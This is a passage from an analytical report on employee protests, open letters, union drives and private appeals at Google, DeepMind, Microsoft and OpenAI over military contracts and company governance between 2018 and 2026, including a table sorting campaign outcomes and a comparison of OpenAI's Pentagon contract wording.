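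Turner replies that someone who takes part in a company's decisions faces the same pressure as a board, also has shares and friendships there, and doesn't have to explain a decision to anyone. His framework also relied on trust, but only that the chief scientist would be reasonable long enough to appoint the review body. I think the two men disagree partly about what a safeguard is for. Hassabis wants one that makes the right decision, and Turner would settle for one that makes a bad decision visible.

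The 2014 condition lasted about eleven years, compared with less than seven for the weapons pledge that Google made after the Maven protest. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement that dropped Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance, though he later said that "nothing's changed about our principles". By December 2025 the Pentagon was running a chatbot built on Gemini, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. If the condition still existed by then, it no longer restrained anything. The comparison is a little generous to the founders, since Google never released the agreement and outsiders can't check its exact terms or how strictly the company kept to them.

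DeepMind is also less independent than it was. Its new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai as a senior vice-president and does not have the title of chief executive, according to Fortune.

### Appeals that may have succeeded

The best recent candidate for a success is also at Google, though outsiders don't know whether it involved a private appeal. Early in 2026 the company entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology for controlling swarms of autonomous drones by voice. The Pentagon selected Google's proposal, among others, but on 11 February Google told the government it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The Next Web reports that Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing".

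On this report's scale of outcomes, that is a reversal. It happened in the same month that Turner was writing to Dean, with no reported petition or walkout. Turner learned of it late and took it as evidence that Google's ethics review has some force on some projects. Presumably somebody inside the company argued that Google shouldn't build this, and won. The contest was also much easier to give up than the classified deal, because software for steering armed drones is obviously a weapons project, whereas access to a general-purpose model is one step removed. The Pentagon also had not threatened to punish companies that dropped out.

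A success like this can stay hidden because a company that withdraws for ethical reasons may officially give a different explanation so as not to offend the customer. The public learned of the ethics review only because Bloomberg saw the records, more than two months later. Even though Turner's appeal failed, he withheld most of what Dean said at lunch, and he avoided reporters throughout his campaign because he wanted to do right by people like Dean. An employee whose appeal had succeeded would have even more reason to be discreet.

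An older case became public years later through court exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In September 2017, when OpenAI's founders were discussing a new for-profit structure, Ilya Sutskever privately emailed Musk on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, objecting that the structure could leave Musk with absolute control over an extremely powerful AI. Musk reacted angrily and threatened to stop funding the organisation. The structure was never adopted, and Musk left the board the following February. Sutskever and Brockman succeeded in that Musk did not gain control, but they were co-founders whose cooperation he needed, much like DeepMind's founders in 2014.

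Few other cases have a written record that an outsider can check. In 2023 senior figures at OpenAI also took complaints about Sam Altman privately to its board, and that appeal is well known mainly because it succeeded so briefly. The documented successes mostly involve founders, whose cooperation the other side could not easily do without. Founders may win more often, but journalists and courts also take more interest in their emails than in a research engineer's. An engineer who persuades a manager to delay a release will rarely appear in these sources.

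### Engineers with ordinary concerns

Surveys and interviews are a better guide to what happens to everyone else. *It's about Power* (Widder et al., 2023) collected ethical concerns from 115 software engineers through a survey and from 21 in interviews. The participants came from five continents, and some worked for nonprofits, contractors or companies outside the technology industry. They could raise any concern they had, whereas many earlier studies had asked only how engineers applied a principle someone else had chosen, such as fairness.

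The engineers were worried about military work, surveillance, privacy and advertising. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their whole industry should exist. An engineer's chances of settling a concern privately surely depend on where it falls in that range. A team can fix a bug without consulting anyone, and a manager may be able to change how long a product stores personal data. But if an engineer thinks the company shouldn't sell advertising, even a sympathetic colleague can't settle that in an informal conversation.

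Widder and his colleagues found that personal insecurity and the company's incentives both limited what engineers could do. Someone whose right to live in a country depends on the job, for example, risks much more by objecting than someone with savings and other offers. Even engineers in relatively strong positions often lacked the power to resolve their concerns. This fits the experience of Turner, who was secure enough to resign with no job to go to and well enough placed to reach the head of his laboratory.

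The study can't show how often attempts succeed, because people with unresolved complaints may have been keener to take part, and engineers whose concerns were settled quickly may no longer think of them as ethical concerns. It has stronger evidence on why attempts stall. Widder and his colleagues conclude that training engineers to spot ethical problems is not enough, because many already see them but can't do anything about them. They recommend helping engineers build power, including collective power, to resolve the problems they find.

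## Open letters, walkouts and sit-ins at Google and Microsoft

Widder and his colleagues recommended that engineers build collective power, and Google's employees have made the most visible attempts in the industry. They wrote to Sundar Pichai in 2018 and again in 2026, asking him to give up work for the Pentagon, and he agreed only the first time.

### Project Maven

Google joined Project Maven as a subcontractor in 2017 without telling most of its staff. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that several senior engineers were raising concerns internally before most of their colleagues had heard of the project. Early in 2018 an employee described it in an unauthorised post on the company's internal social network. A group of employees then wrote to Pichai asking him to cancel the project.

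Executives said Maven was defensive, and they held three town halls on the ethics of AI. At the weekly all-hands meeting in March, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid working on military technology asked how she could tell management that this was not okay. Sergey Brin replied that being able to ask the question there was itself a powerful voice. The organisers made sure somebody asked about Maven every week. They also handed out stickers, made mocking memes and counted the people who quit. In April somebody leaked the letter to the *New York Times*.

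In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out building weapons. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* gives roughly 4,000 signatures and at least 12 resignations. Other signature counts range from Belfield's 3,000 to nearly 5,000 in Kowitt's article, probably because people kept signing after the leak.

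Pichai played down the protest at a conference that autumn, saying "We don't run the company by referendum" and explaining that he had listened to the people actually working on AI. An executive who wanted to discourage further protests would say this whether or not the protest had worked, so the timing is better evidence of its effect. Google's leaders had spent the spring telling staff that Maven was worthwhile, but they gave it up about two months after the letter reached the press.

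The victory was limited. Employees had asked Pichai to cancel the Maven contract, but Google kept it until it expired in March 2019. Palantir then took over the work, and The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the military has used Maven to select targets in the Iran conflict. The principles did restrain Google for a while. Turner credits them with Google's 2018 withdrawal from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, although Google also said at the time that it lacked some of the required government certifications.

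### Dragonfly, the walkout and the ethics council

In August 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was secretly developing Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would block results on subjects such as human rights and democracy. Google had closed its earlier Chinese search engine in 2010 after hackers attacked the company, and some employees saw the closure as the best proof of Google's principles. Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, told Kowitt that he was the sixth or seventh person to give Dragonfly as a reason for quitting. In September he wrote to the US Senate's Commerce Committee, which had called Google's chief privacy officer to testify. Pichai described the project as an experiment. By the end of the year Google had told everyone working on Dragonfly that they were moving to other work.

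Staff protest is only one possible cause of that decision. Senators were also asking questions, and The Intercept reported in December that members of Google's privacy team had complained that the project's leaders withheld information from them. Dragonfly then lost a data source it relied on. If that account is right, the decision was partly due to an internal objection from people whose job gave them a right to be consulted. Turner had no such right when he wrote to Google's policy staff in 2026.

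The walkout of 1 November 2018 was about how Google treated its employees. A week earlier, the *New York Times* had reported that Google gave Andy Rubin, a former executive, a $90 million exit package despite finding an accusation of sexual misconduct against him credible. Rubin said the article contained inaccuracies. About 20,000 employees in 50 cities walked out, starting in Tokyo. Google's management described its activists as a small but vocal group, which is hard to reconcile with a walkout by nearly a fifth of its workforce of just over 100,000.

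The organisers' demands included a board seat for an employee representative and an end to forced arbitration, which requires employees to settle disputes privately instead of suing. Google dropped forced arbitration for harassment claims about a week later, and for all employment disputes in February 2019. It did not give employees a board seat.

In March 2019 Google appointed an outside council to advise it on AI ethics. Employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, who was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google disbanded the whole council in early April, little more than a week after announcing it, although the protesters had only wanted James replaced. In 2026 DeepMind's staff were asking for an independent ethics body.

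Google could easily do without what it gave up in these four cases. Maven was worth a few million dollars to the company, and Dragonfly had never launched. Ending forced arbitration exposed Google to more lawsuits but lost it no customers. Luders's theory predicts that Google would make such minor concessions under pressure. Google's staff were also losing confidence in its leaders at the time of the protests. In an annual survey that employees leaked in February 2019, 74 per cent expressed confidence in Pichai and his team, down 18 percentage points from the year before.

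Employees lost some of their means of protest in the process. At an all-hands meeting in August 2018, known to staff as TGIF, somebody passed Brin's and Pichai's remarks to a *New York Times* reporter, who posted them online as they spoke. "That ruined TGIF forever," engineer Colin McMillen told Kowitt. Liz Fong-Jones, a Google engineer who had once persuaded executives internally to let people use pseudonyms on the company's social network, had foreseen the problem. In January 2018 she and 14 other current and former employees went to *Wired* because management had failed to stop colleagues from leaking their messages to hostile websites. Fong-Jones defended speaking to reporters about working conditions, which American labour law protects, but opposed leaks about products because they gave management a good reason to tell staff less.

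### The letter of April 2026

By 2026 Google had rebuilt the military business that the Maven protest had interrupted. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it dropped the weapons pledge. In March 2026 it supplied the Pentagon's three million personnel with AI agents for unclassified tasks such as summarising meetings and building budgets. That month a Pentagon official confirmed that talks about classified work had begun.

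The employees who wrote to Pichai in April asked him to refuse all classified work. Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so Google can't see what military users ask Gemini or what they do with the answers. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that, according to the organisers, Google had proposed contract terms against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human control. The organisers considered these terms unenforceable. Their demand was simple to explain but hard to grant, because Pichai could not meet it by improving the contract. Turner, who was running his private campaign at the same time, signed the letter although he thought a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong place to draw the line.

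More than 20 of the signers were directors, senior directors or vice-presidents, which is unusual for such a protest. Two-thirds agreed to publish their names, and the rest stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. Reports that day put the number of signers between 560 and a little over 600, presumably because employees were still adding their names.

Google signed the contract soon after the letter became public. Employees were already signing the letter over the weekend of 25 and 26 April, and the organisers sent it to Pichai and the press on Monday 27 April. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) appeared that day at 12.10 p.m. in Washington, or 9.10 a.m. in California. AFP's article the same day described the two sides as still negotiating. Google signed at 4 p.m. that Monday, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg, which did not give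 a time zone. The signing came about four hours after the first report of the letter if the source meant Washington time, or about seven hours after it if the source meant California time.

The deal became public on Tuesday, when The Information reported it, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. A Google spokesperson called the deal an extension of an agreement from the previous November.

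A contract like this takes more than an afternoon to draft and agree, so the letter reached Pichai when there was almost nothing left to decide. It had about a thousand signatures by early May, but management did not change its position. René Mayrhofer, who had worked on Android security since 2017, wrote his farewell note on 18 May, according to TechSpot. His reasons included the Pentagon deal and, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026), Google's retreat from its environmental commitments. Sofia Liguori stopped working the day after the deal, using up sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October.

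Liguori's resignation did win a concession, but on a different subject. DeepMind's employment contracts forbade staff to disparage the company for the rest of their lives. She broke that rule by speaking to reporters, and she made its terms public. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that DeepMind researchers challenged the clause and that Google said it would ease the terms for new hires. Breese's *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026) reports that in the first week of November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Public pressure could therefore still change Google's policy in 2026, within about two weeks. As with forced arbitration in 2018, employees won a change to their own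 terms of employment that did not lose the company any customers.

### The union drive at DeepMind

DeepMind staff in London have meanwhile tried to move from protest to permanent collective bargaining. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises reporting by *Wired*, traces the union drive to February 2025, when Google's parent company dropped the weapons pledge. In early May 2026, about a week after the signing, the organisers asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite as representatives of around 1,000 staff.

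*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) lists the workers' demands. They wanted the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military to stop using Google's AI, the weapons pledge restored, an independent ethics body, and the right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds. The Communication Workers Union said that 98 per cent of its members at DeepMind had backed the request. Only union members voted, so the figure is weak evidence of opinion among other staff.

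Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that on 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered to meet them through ACAS, Britain's public mediation service. John Chadfield, the Communication Workers Union's national officer for technology, complained that management had left the meetings to human resources staff, who treated them as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles disputes over recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Google said that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides of the question. At the start of December the committee had not announced a date for a ballot, but the organisers expected one soon and hoped that more than half of the London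 staff would vote.

Even a successful ballot might not give staff a say over the Pentagon contract. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports Google's argument that the union could bargain only over subjects such as hours and holiday pay. The right to refuse work on moral grounds looks like the easiest of the four demands to present as a working condition, and it could also be the most disruptive. If enough engineers used it, Google would struggle to staff a weapons project even with the contract in force. The right to refuse would do much less to obstruct the sale of a model Google has already built.

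A recognised union would also outlast any single campaign. The people who signed the April letter had no agreed next step once Google ignored them, whereas a union has members, officers and a procedure for calling a strike. One DeepMind researcher told Fortune, in terms close to Luders's, that the purpose was to make controversial projects too costly to be worth continuing. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need constant maintenance, but she did not think a strike was near.

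Some of the unions' recent progress owes more to a new UK law than to protest. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reports that Google agreed in November to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices after the law gave unions the right to enter workplaces.

### Why the same tactic stopped working

Employees most often blame a job market weakened by layoffs. The third of signers who hid their names were evidently worried. Yet in July 2026 more than 4,500 Google workers, about as many as signed the Maven letter, signed a petition for protection against layoffs, as TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026) reports. People may be more willing to sign to protect their own jobs than to oppose a contract, but fear had clearly not made large petitions impossible. The layoff explanation is weaker still at DeepMind, where Steinhorn's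 sources say there have been no layoffs in years and the human resources team worries about losing people.

The job market may better explain the difference in resignations. At least 12 people resigned over Maven, while few are known to have resigned over the classified deal before the autumn, by which time the contract had been running for months.

The closing of internal forums made organising harder. Maven's opponents found one another on an internal social network and could question the founders every week. Liguori had much less freedom to speak. After she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, a senior manager refused to let her raise Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, at a team meeting. She began posting news articles about it in internal channels, but moderators deleted those that contained the word "genocide", citing a rule against aggressive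 language.

Even so, the April 2026 letter gathered about a thousand signatures within roughly a week of its release. The Maven letter had months to grow, which may explain some of the gap between the totals.

The letter came too late to prevent the signing, but an earlier one seems unlikely to have ended the talks. Staff had objected in February, when there was plenty of time, and had got no further. An earlier letter might still have helped whoever was proposing limits to the Pentagon. Google had also already signed the Maven contract when that protest began, and it still backed out. It could do so easily by letting the contract expire, whereas in 2026 it would have had to break an agreement it had just made.

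Rivals' behaviour changed the argument inside Google more than it changed the competition for contracts. Other companies were also willing to do military work in 2018, and Palantir was ready to take over Maven, but Google would have looked unusual among companies known mainly for consumer products if it had stayed in the project. By late April 2026 OpenAI and xAI had agreed to classified use, so refusing would have been the unusual choice. A spokesperson told the *New York Times* that Google was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of AI and technology companies supporting national security, an answer its executives could not have given during the Maven protest.

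Government pressure is the hardest explanation to dismiss. Google suffered no known punishment for abandoning Maven, but by April 2026 Anthropic's blacklisting had shown what could happen to a company that refused. Still, Google signed about ten weeks before the Pentagon's July deadline, after more than three years of building up its defence work. Its leaders seem to have both wanted the contract and feared the consequences of refusing it, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

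Of the possible causes, the end of the weapons pledge probably mattered least. It deprived employees of an argument, since Mayer and colleagues found that moral appeals work best when they fit the organisation's stated values. But the pledge covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and Google could have argued that a general-purpose model did not fit that description. Google had also won its share of the $9 billion cloud contract while the pledge was in force. Dropping the pledge matters more as evidence that Google's leaders had changed their minds about military work more than a year before the letter arrived.

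The forums and the job market probably account for how many people protested and how boldly, while Google's answer depended more on what it stood to lose by refusing. Two cases can't settle this. A smaller contract under a friendlier government would be a fairer test of whether Google's employees have lost the power they had in 2018.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft employees were also objecting to military work by 2019. Their best-known campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, began in 2024 and is named after the company's cloud service. Its members want Microsoft to end its contracts with the Israeli military and government. In April 2025 two employees interrupted the company's fiftieth-anniversary celebrations. In May Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could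 not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that the Israeli military's surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Nine days later Microsoft announced an outside review. Protesters set up a camp on its Redmond campus, and on 26 August some of them occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. On 25 September Smith told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report. Microsoft had therefore cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

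Employees had asked for much more. Microsoft kept its other Israeli business, including its cybersecurity work, and the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. On the scale of outcomes, this counts as changed terms. But few employee campaigns against a military customer have won as much, and Microsoft made the change during the war in Gaza.

### How much was protest and how much was the press

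The timing suggests that press coverage influenced Microsoft more than protest did. More than a year of protest had led to a review that cleared the company, while the *Guardian*'s report led to a concession within seven weeks. Smith credited the newspaper in his message to staff. Like Pichai after Maven, he had a reason not to credit protesters, since doing so would invite more sit-ins. But the decision itself supports the same conclusion, because Microsoft stopped what the journalists had documented and continued almost everything else that the protesters wanted it to stop.

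The report gave Microsoft's executives new information about a customer whose stored data the company said it did not look at. It also described mass surveillance of civilians, which Microsoft's terms of service prohibited. A sit-in could not have done either. Smith could act by enforcing an existing rule, without conceding that the protesters were right about the war or about Israel.

Employees still made a significant contribution. The *Guardian* worked partly from leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people inside the company. Some of the most effective dissenters may have been those who talked quietly to a reporter, though outsiders can't tell whether the campaign encouraged them. The protests also meant that customers and staff were already paying attention when the report appeared, and a company can more easily ignore a single critical article when its employees aren't protesting.

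Google has kept its Project Nimbus contract with Israel despite damaging press reports since at least 2022, when The Intercept obtained training documents showing which AI tools Israeli ministries could use. In April 2024, employees sat in at Google's offices in New York and California to demand an end to the contract, and Google dismissed many of them. Leaked documents in October 2025 revealed that Google and Amazon had agreed to use a secret code to warn Israel if a foreign court ordered them to hand over its data. Google has said that the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military uses.

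The contract may explain much of the difference. Breese reports that it bars Google and Amazon from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government entities. Google could not have copied Microsoft's concession without breaking its agreement with the Israeli government. Employees who want their company to be able to cut off a customer later therefore have the most to gain from acting before it signs, while that right is still negotiable.

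In Google's earlier campaigns, protest and press coverage worked together so closely that their effects are hard to separate. Internal pressure over Maven led to town halls, but Google decided to withdraw only after the letter leaked. In the Rubin case the newspaper report came first, and Google changed its arbitration rules only after 20,000 people walked out. Journalists can expose wrongdoing but rarely tell a company what to do instead. Here the organisers turned the *New York Times* report on one executive's exit package into a demand about everyone's contracts.

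The table below sorts the campaigns by the scale of outcomes used earlier.

| Campaign | Main demand | Tactics | Outcome | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel a Pentagon contract | Letter, questions at staff meetings, resignations | Reversal when the contract expired, and a new procedure (the AI principles) | Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025 |
| Dragonfly, 2018 | Stop a censored search engine for China | Internal objections, resignations, a letter to the Senate | Reversal | No public sign of a revival |
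| Google walkout, November 2018 | End forced arbitration, put an employee on the board | Walkout by 20,000 people | Changed terms on arbitration, no change on the board | Apparently; a US law of 2022 also lets employees take harassment claims to court |
| Ethics council, 2019 | Remove one member | Petition and public criticism | Google disbanded the whole council | Yes, and DeepMind staff now want an independent ethics body |
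| Project Nimbus, 2024 | End a cloud contract with Israel | Sit-ins | No change, and retaliation | – |
| April letter, 2026 | Refuse all classified military work | Open letter, later resignations | No change | – |
| DeepMind's gag clause, 2026 | Allow former staff to criticise the company | A public resignation, researchers' objections | Changed terms | Too early to say |
| DeepMind union drive, 2026 | End military use, restore the pledge, allow staff to refuse work | Request for recognition, then an application for a ballot | Undecided in early December 2026 | – |
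| No Azure for Apartheid, from 2024 | End Microsoft's contracts with the Israeli military and government | Disruptions, a camp, a sit-in, alongside press reports | Changed terms for one unit | No known reversal, but the unit reportedly planned to use Amazon instead |

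## Staff pressure at OpenAI: the 2023 ultimatum, the Pentagon contract and the super PAC

OpenAI had only about 770 employees in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened over two days to leave. The directors who had dismissed Sam Altman took him back. Google, by contrast, could have carried on without any few hundred of the 20,000 or so employees who walked out in 2018. In 2026 OpenAI's leaders also made concessions over a Pentagon contract and the political donations of the company's president. Staff had complained about both, but so had outsiders, so it is harder to say what staff achieved.

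### A private case against the chief executive

The 2023 crisis started with a private appeal. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, described it in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but thought it impossible until a series of departures left a board that was no longer obviously friendly to Altman.

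Sutskever took his complaints to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They asked for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

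The directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. At the trial in May 2026, Toner testified that they had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, Fortune (2026) reported. Few private appeals are likely to have achieved as much. The people Sutskever approached, unlike Jeff Dean at Google, had the final say.

Altman's removal lasted five days. The secrecy that protected the appeal also left the rest of the company unprepared. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way, and he could hardly have asked them without alerting Altman. The board's announcement said only that Altman had not been consistently candid, and it included no evidence. When Sutskever invited employees on the company's messaging system to meet their new chief executive, they replied with a stream of middle-finger emojis, according to a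 news report that Today in the Markets reposted.

Secrecy also weakened the evidence. Sutskever had relied on Murati's word for several episodes without speaking to the other people involved. He told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Anyone building a private case against a powerful executive has this difficulty, because each witness they consult might tell others.

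### Why the threat to leave was credible

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, who had quit in protest, announced that they were going to Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner. By Monday 20 November more than 500 employees had signed a letter telling the board to resign and reinstate Altman, and threatening to follow him to Microsoft if it didn't. By Tuesday evening all but 20 employees had signed.

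Most threats to resign are hard to believe because resigning is expensive, but Microsoft had made it much less expensive for OpenAI's staff. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave, which Fortune (2023) argued forced the board to act. Another Microsoft executive promised to match people's pay. Employees who left would normally still have lost the chance to sell their OpenAI shares. That autumn, investors were preparing to buy shares from staff at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, but Altman's dismissal had put the sale in doubt. Staying under the existing board could therefore cost employees as much as leaving, and Altman's return was the most likely way to save the sale.

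The signatures don't show how many people would have left. By Tuesday night only 20 people hadn't signed, which made them conspicuous. Sutskever signed three days after helping to remove Altman. He testified in 2026 that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed, so his signature is better evidence that he feared a collapse than that he had new confidence in Altman.

The directors didn't need to know exactly how many employees would leave, since losing even half would have crippled OpenAI. It was less clear that this would sway them, because a nonprofit controlled the company and its directors owed their duty to its mission rather than to shareholders. According to Sutskever, when executives warned the board that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, Toner answered that this would be consistent with the mission. A director who held that view would feel less pressure from a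 threat to ruin the company.

The directors also looked for a way to run OpenAI without Altman. Sutskever remembered a call that weekend about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. He was very unhappy with the idea, but the other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended.

After that, the board had very little to gain by holding out. If the staff moved to Microsoft, Altman would run much the same research there, and the directors would have no authority over it. The staff's departure would have damaged the company and defeated the purpose of dismissing him.

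This was a reversal on the scale of outcomes, though employees didn't get everything. D'Angelo stayed on the board, Altman did not at first regain his seat, and the new directors had a law firm investigate the affair. The episode is a poor guide to what staff can do about a weapons contract. In 2023 the employees, the investors and the largest partner all wanted the same thing, and the employees' own money depended on it. If engineers ask a company to refuse a profitable customer, they are asking for something that would lower the value of their own shares, and a large partner is unlikely to guarantee them all new jobs for doing so.

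### One letter for two companies

In late February 2026, while Anthropic faced the Pentagon's ultimatum, current employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, nearly 400 of them from Google. About half the signers gave their names. The organisers worked for neither company.

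The signers argued that Pentagon officials were trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they thought this could succeed only while staff at each company were unaware of the other's position. The letter was horizontal voice across company lines, but it could only show what some employees thought, and resisting the strategy required the two companies' chief executives to trust each other.

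Altman seemed at first to agree with the signers. On Friday 27 February he told employees in a memo that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reported that he told a staff meeting that afternoon that an agreement with the Pentagon was emerging. OpenAI struck the deal within hours, on the same day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI's staff at least heard about it from their chief executive beforehand, whereas Alex Turner learned of Google's deal from a group chat. But with only a few hours' notice, OpenAI's staff had no time to influence the terms.

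The letter eventually gathered almost a thousand signatures. The signers had asked for two limits, and OpenAI could reply that its contract contained both, along with a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The dispute then shifted to what the contract's wording meant.

### What changed in the text

The next day, OpenAI published what it called the relevant language of its contract, and it added clauses on Monday 2 March. Both versions appear in its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

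| Subject | As announced on 28 February | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "all lawful purposes" | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" |
| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | Inside the ban, as "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
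| Military intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not excluded | The department affirmed that they would not use the service without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | The AI may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | No change |

The change about brokers was probably the most useful. Suppose a military office buys the location records of a million phones and asks the model which ones were near a particular protest. Under the first version, the department could have argued that records anyone can buy are not private information, and that a single search is not "unconstrained". The second version forbids deliberately tracking Americans this way.

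The new wording still has gaps. The same office could collect thousands of Americans' records while looking for a foreign suspect and say that it didn't intend to monitor them. Foreigners abroad get no protection. The exclusion of the NSA rests on what the department told OpenAI and isn't in the clauses the company published. The weapons clause forbids only what law or policy already forbids. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at the time, so later changes won't loosen it. The company also relies on its own filters, on running the models only in the cloud, and on involving staff with security clearances, all of which were in place before the backlash.

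The new clauses may not have taken effect as written. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the language but had not formally signed it, while OpenAI described it as part of the agreement. If they did sign, the outcome counts as changed terms, which is better than what Google's staff got two months later.

### What moved Altman

Altman spent the weekend after the deal defending it. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) describes him taking questions on X and conceding that the "optics don't look good". On Monday he wrote to employees that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He then posted the message on X.

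Staff were angry, and so were customers. PC Gamer mentions a report that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by 295 per cent after the announcement. That may be less dramatic than it sounds, because it is a change in a rate. If one user in a thousand normally deletes the app on a given day, that rise would mean about four in a thousand. With hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI would still lose a lot of customers in one weekend.

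Two details suggest that staff mattered. Altman admitted the mistake to them before he admitted it to the public. He also held another staff meeting the next day and acknowledged the personal toll on them, according to LatestLY's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Defends Pentagon Deal Amid Internal Dissent*. But his memo of the previous Friday had reached Axios within hours, so he must have known that a post to staff was also a public statement.

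The critics had also raised a problem Altman could fix. He said there had been "so much focus" on Americans' civil liberties that he wanted the point to be especially clear, and he singled out commercially acquired information. Lawyers could fix the problem in a weekend because it concerned the scope of one phrase. Altman would have had nothing to offer critics who objected to working with the Pentagon at all. The employees who wrote to Sundar Pichai that April made that broader objection and got nothing, although Google's leaders had also been set on their deal for longer.

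It was also easy for OpenAI to concede. Altman asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the contract. The department maintained that it had no intention of spying on Americans, and an official told Axios it was clear from the added language that the dispute had never been about mass surveillance. The Pentagon had just cut off Anthropic, and of the other large developers only xAI had agreed to classified work. OpenAI therefore had more bargaining power that weekend than Google did in April.

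Staff got no say in how the military would use the models. At the meeting on Tuesday 3 March, Altman told them OpenAI doesn't "get to make operational decisions". An employee might think a strike on Iran was good and an invasion of Venezuela bad, he said, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. Altman was willing to change a contract clause under pressure, but giving staff a say over military operations would have been a much larger concession, and the Pentagon would probably have refused it.

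### The president's super PAC

The third dispute concerned the personal money of Greg Brockman, who had returned to OpenAI with Altman in 2023 and was now its president. He and his wife Anna are among the largest backers of Leading the Future, as is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums to help or attack candidates as long as it doesn't coordinate with them. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million in promised backing. It supports candidates who are friendly to the AI industry and campaigns against many who want to regulate it.

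The couple pledged $50 million and gave half of it in 2025. In February 2026 the super PAC told the *New York Times* that the rest would arrive in the first quarter. The group later spent about $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that sets safety rules for the largest AI developers. OpenAI employees criticised Brockman's donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation.

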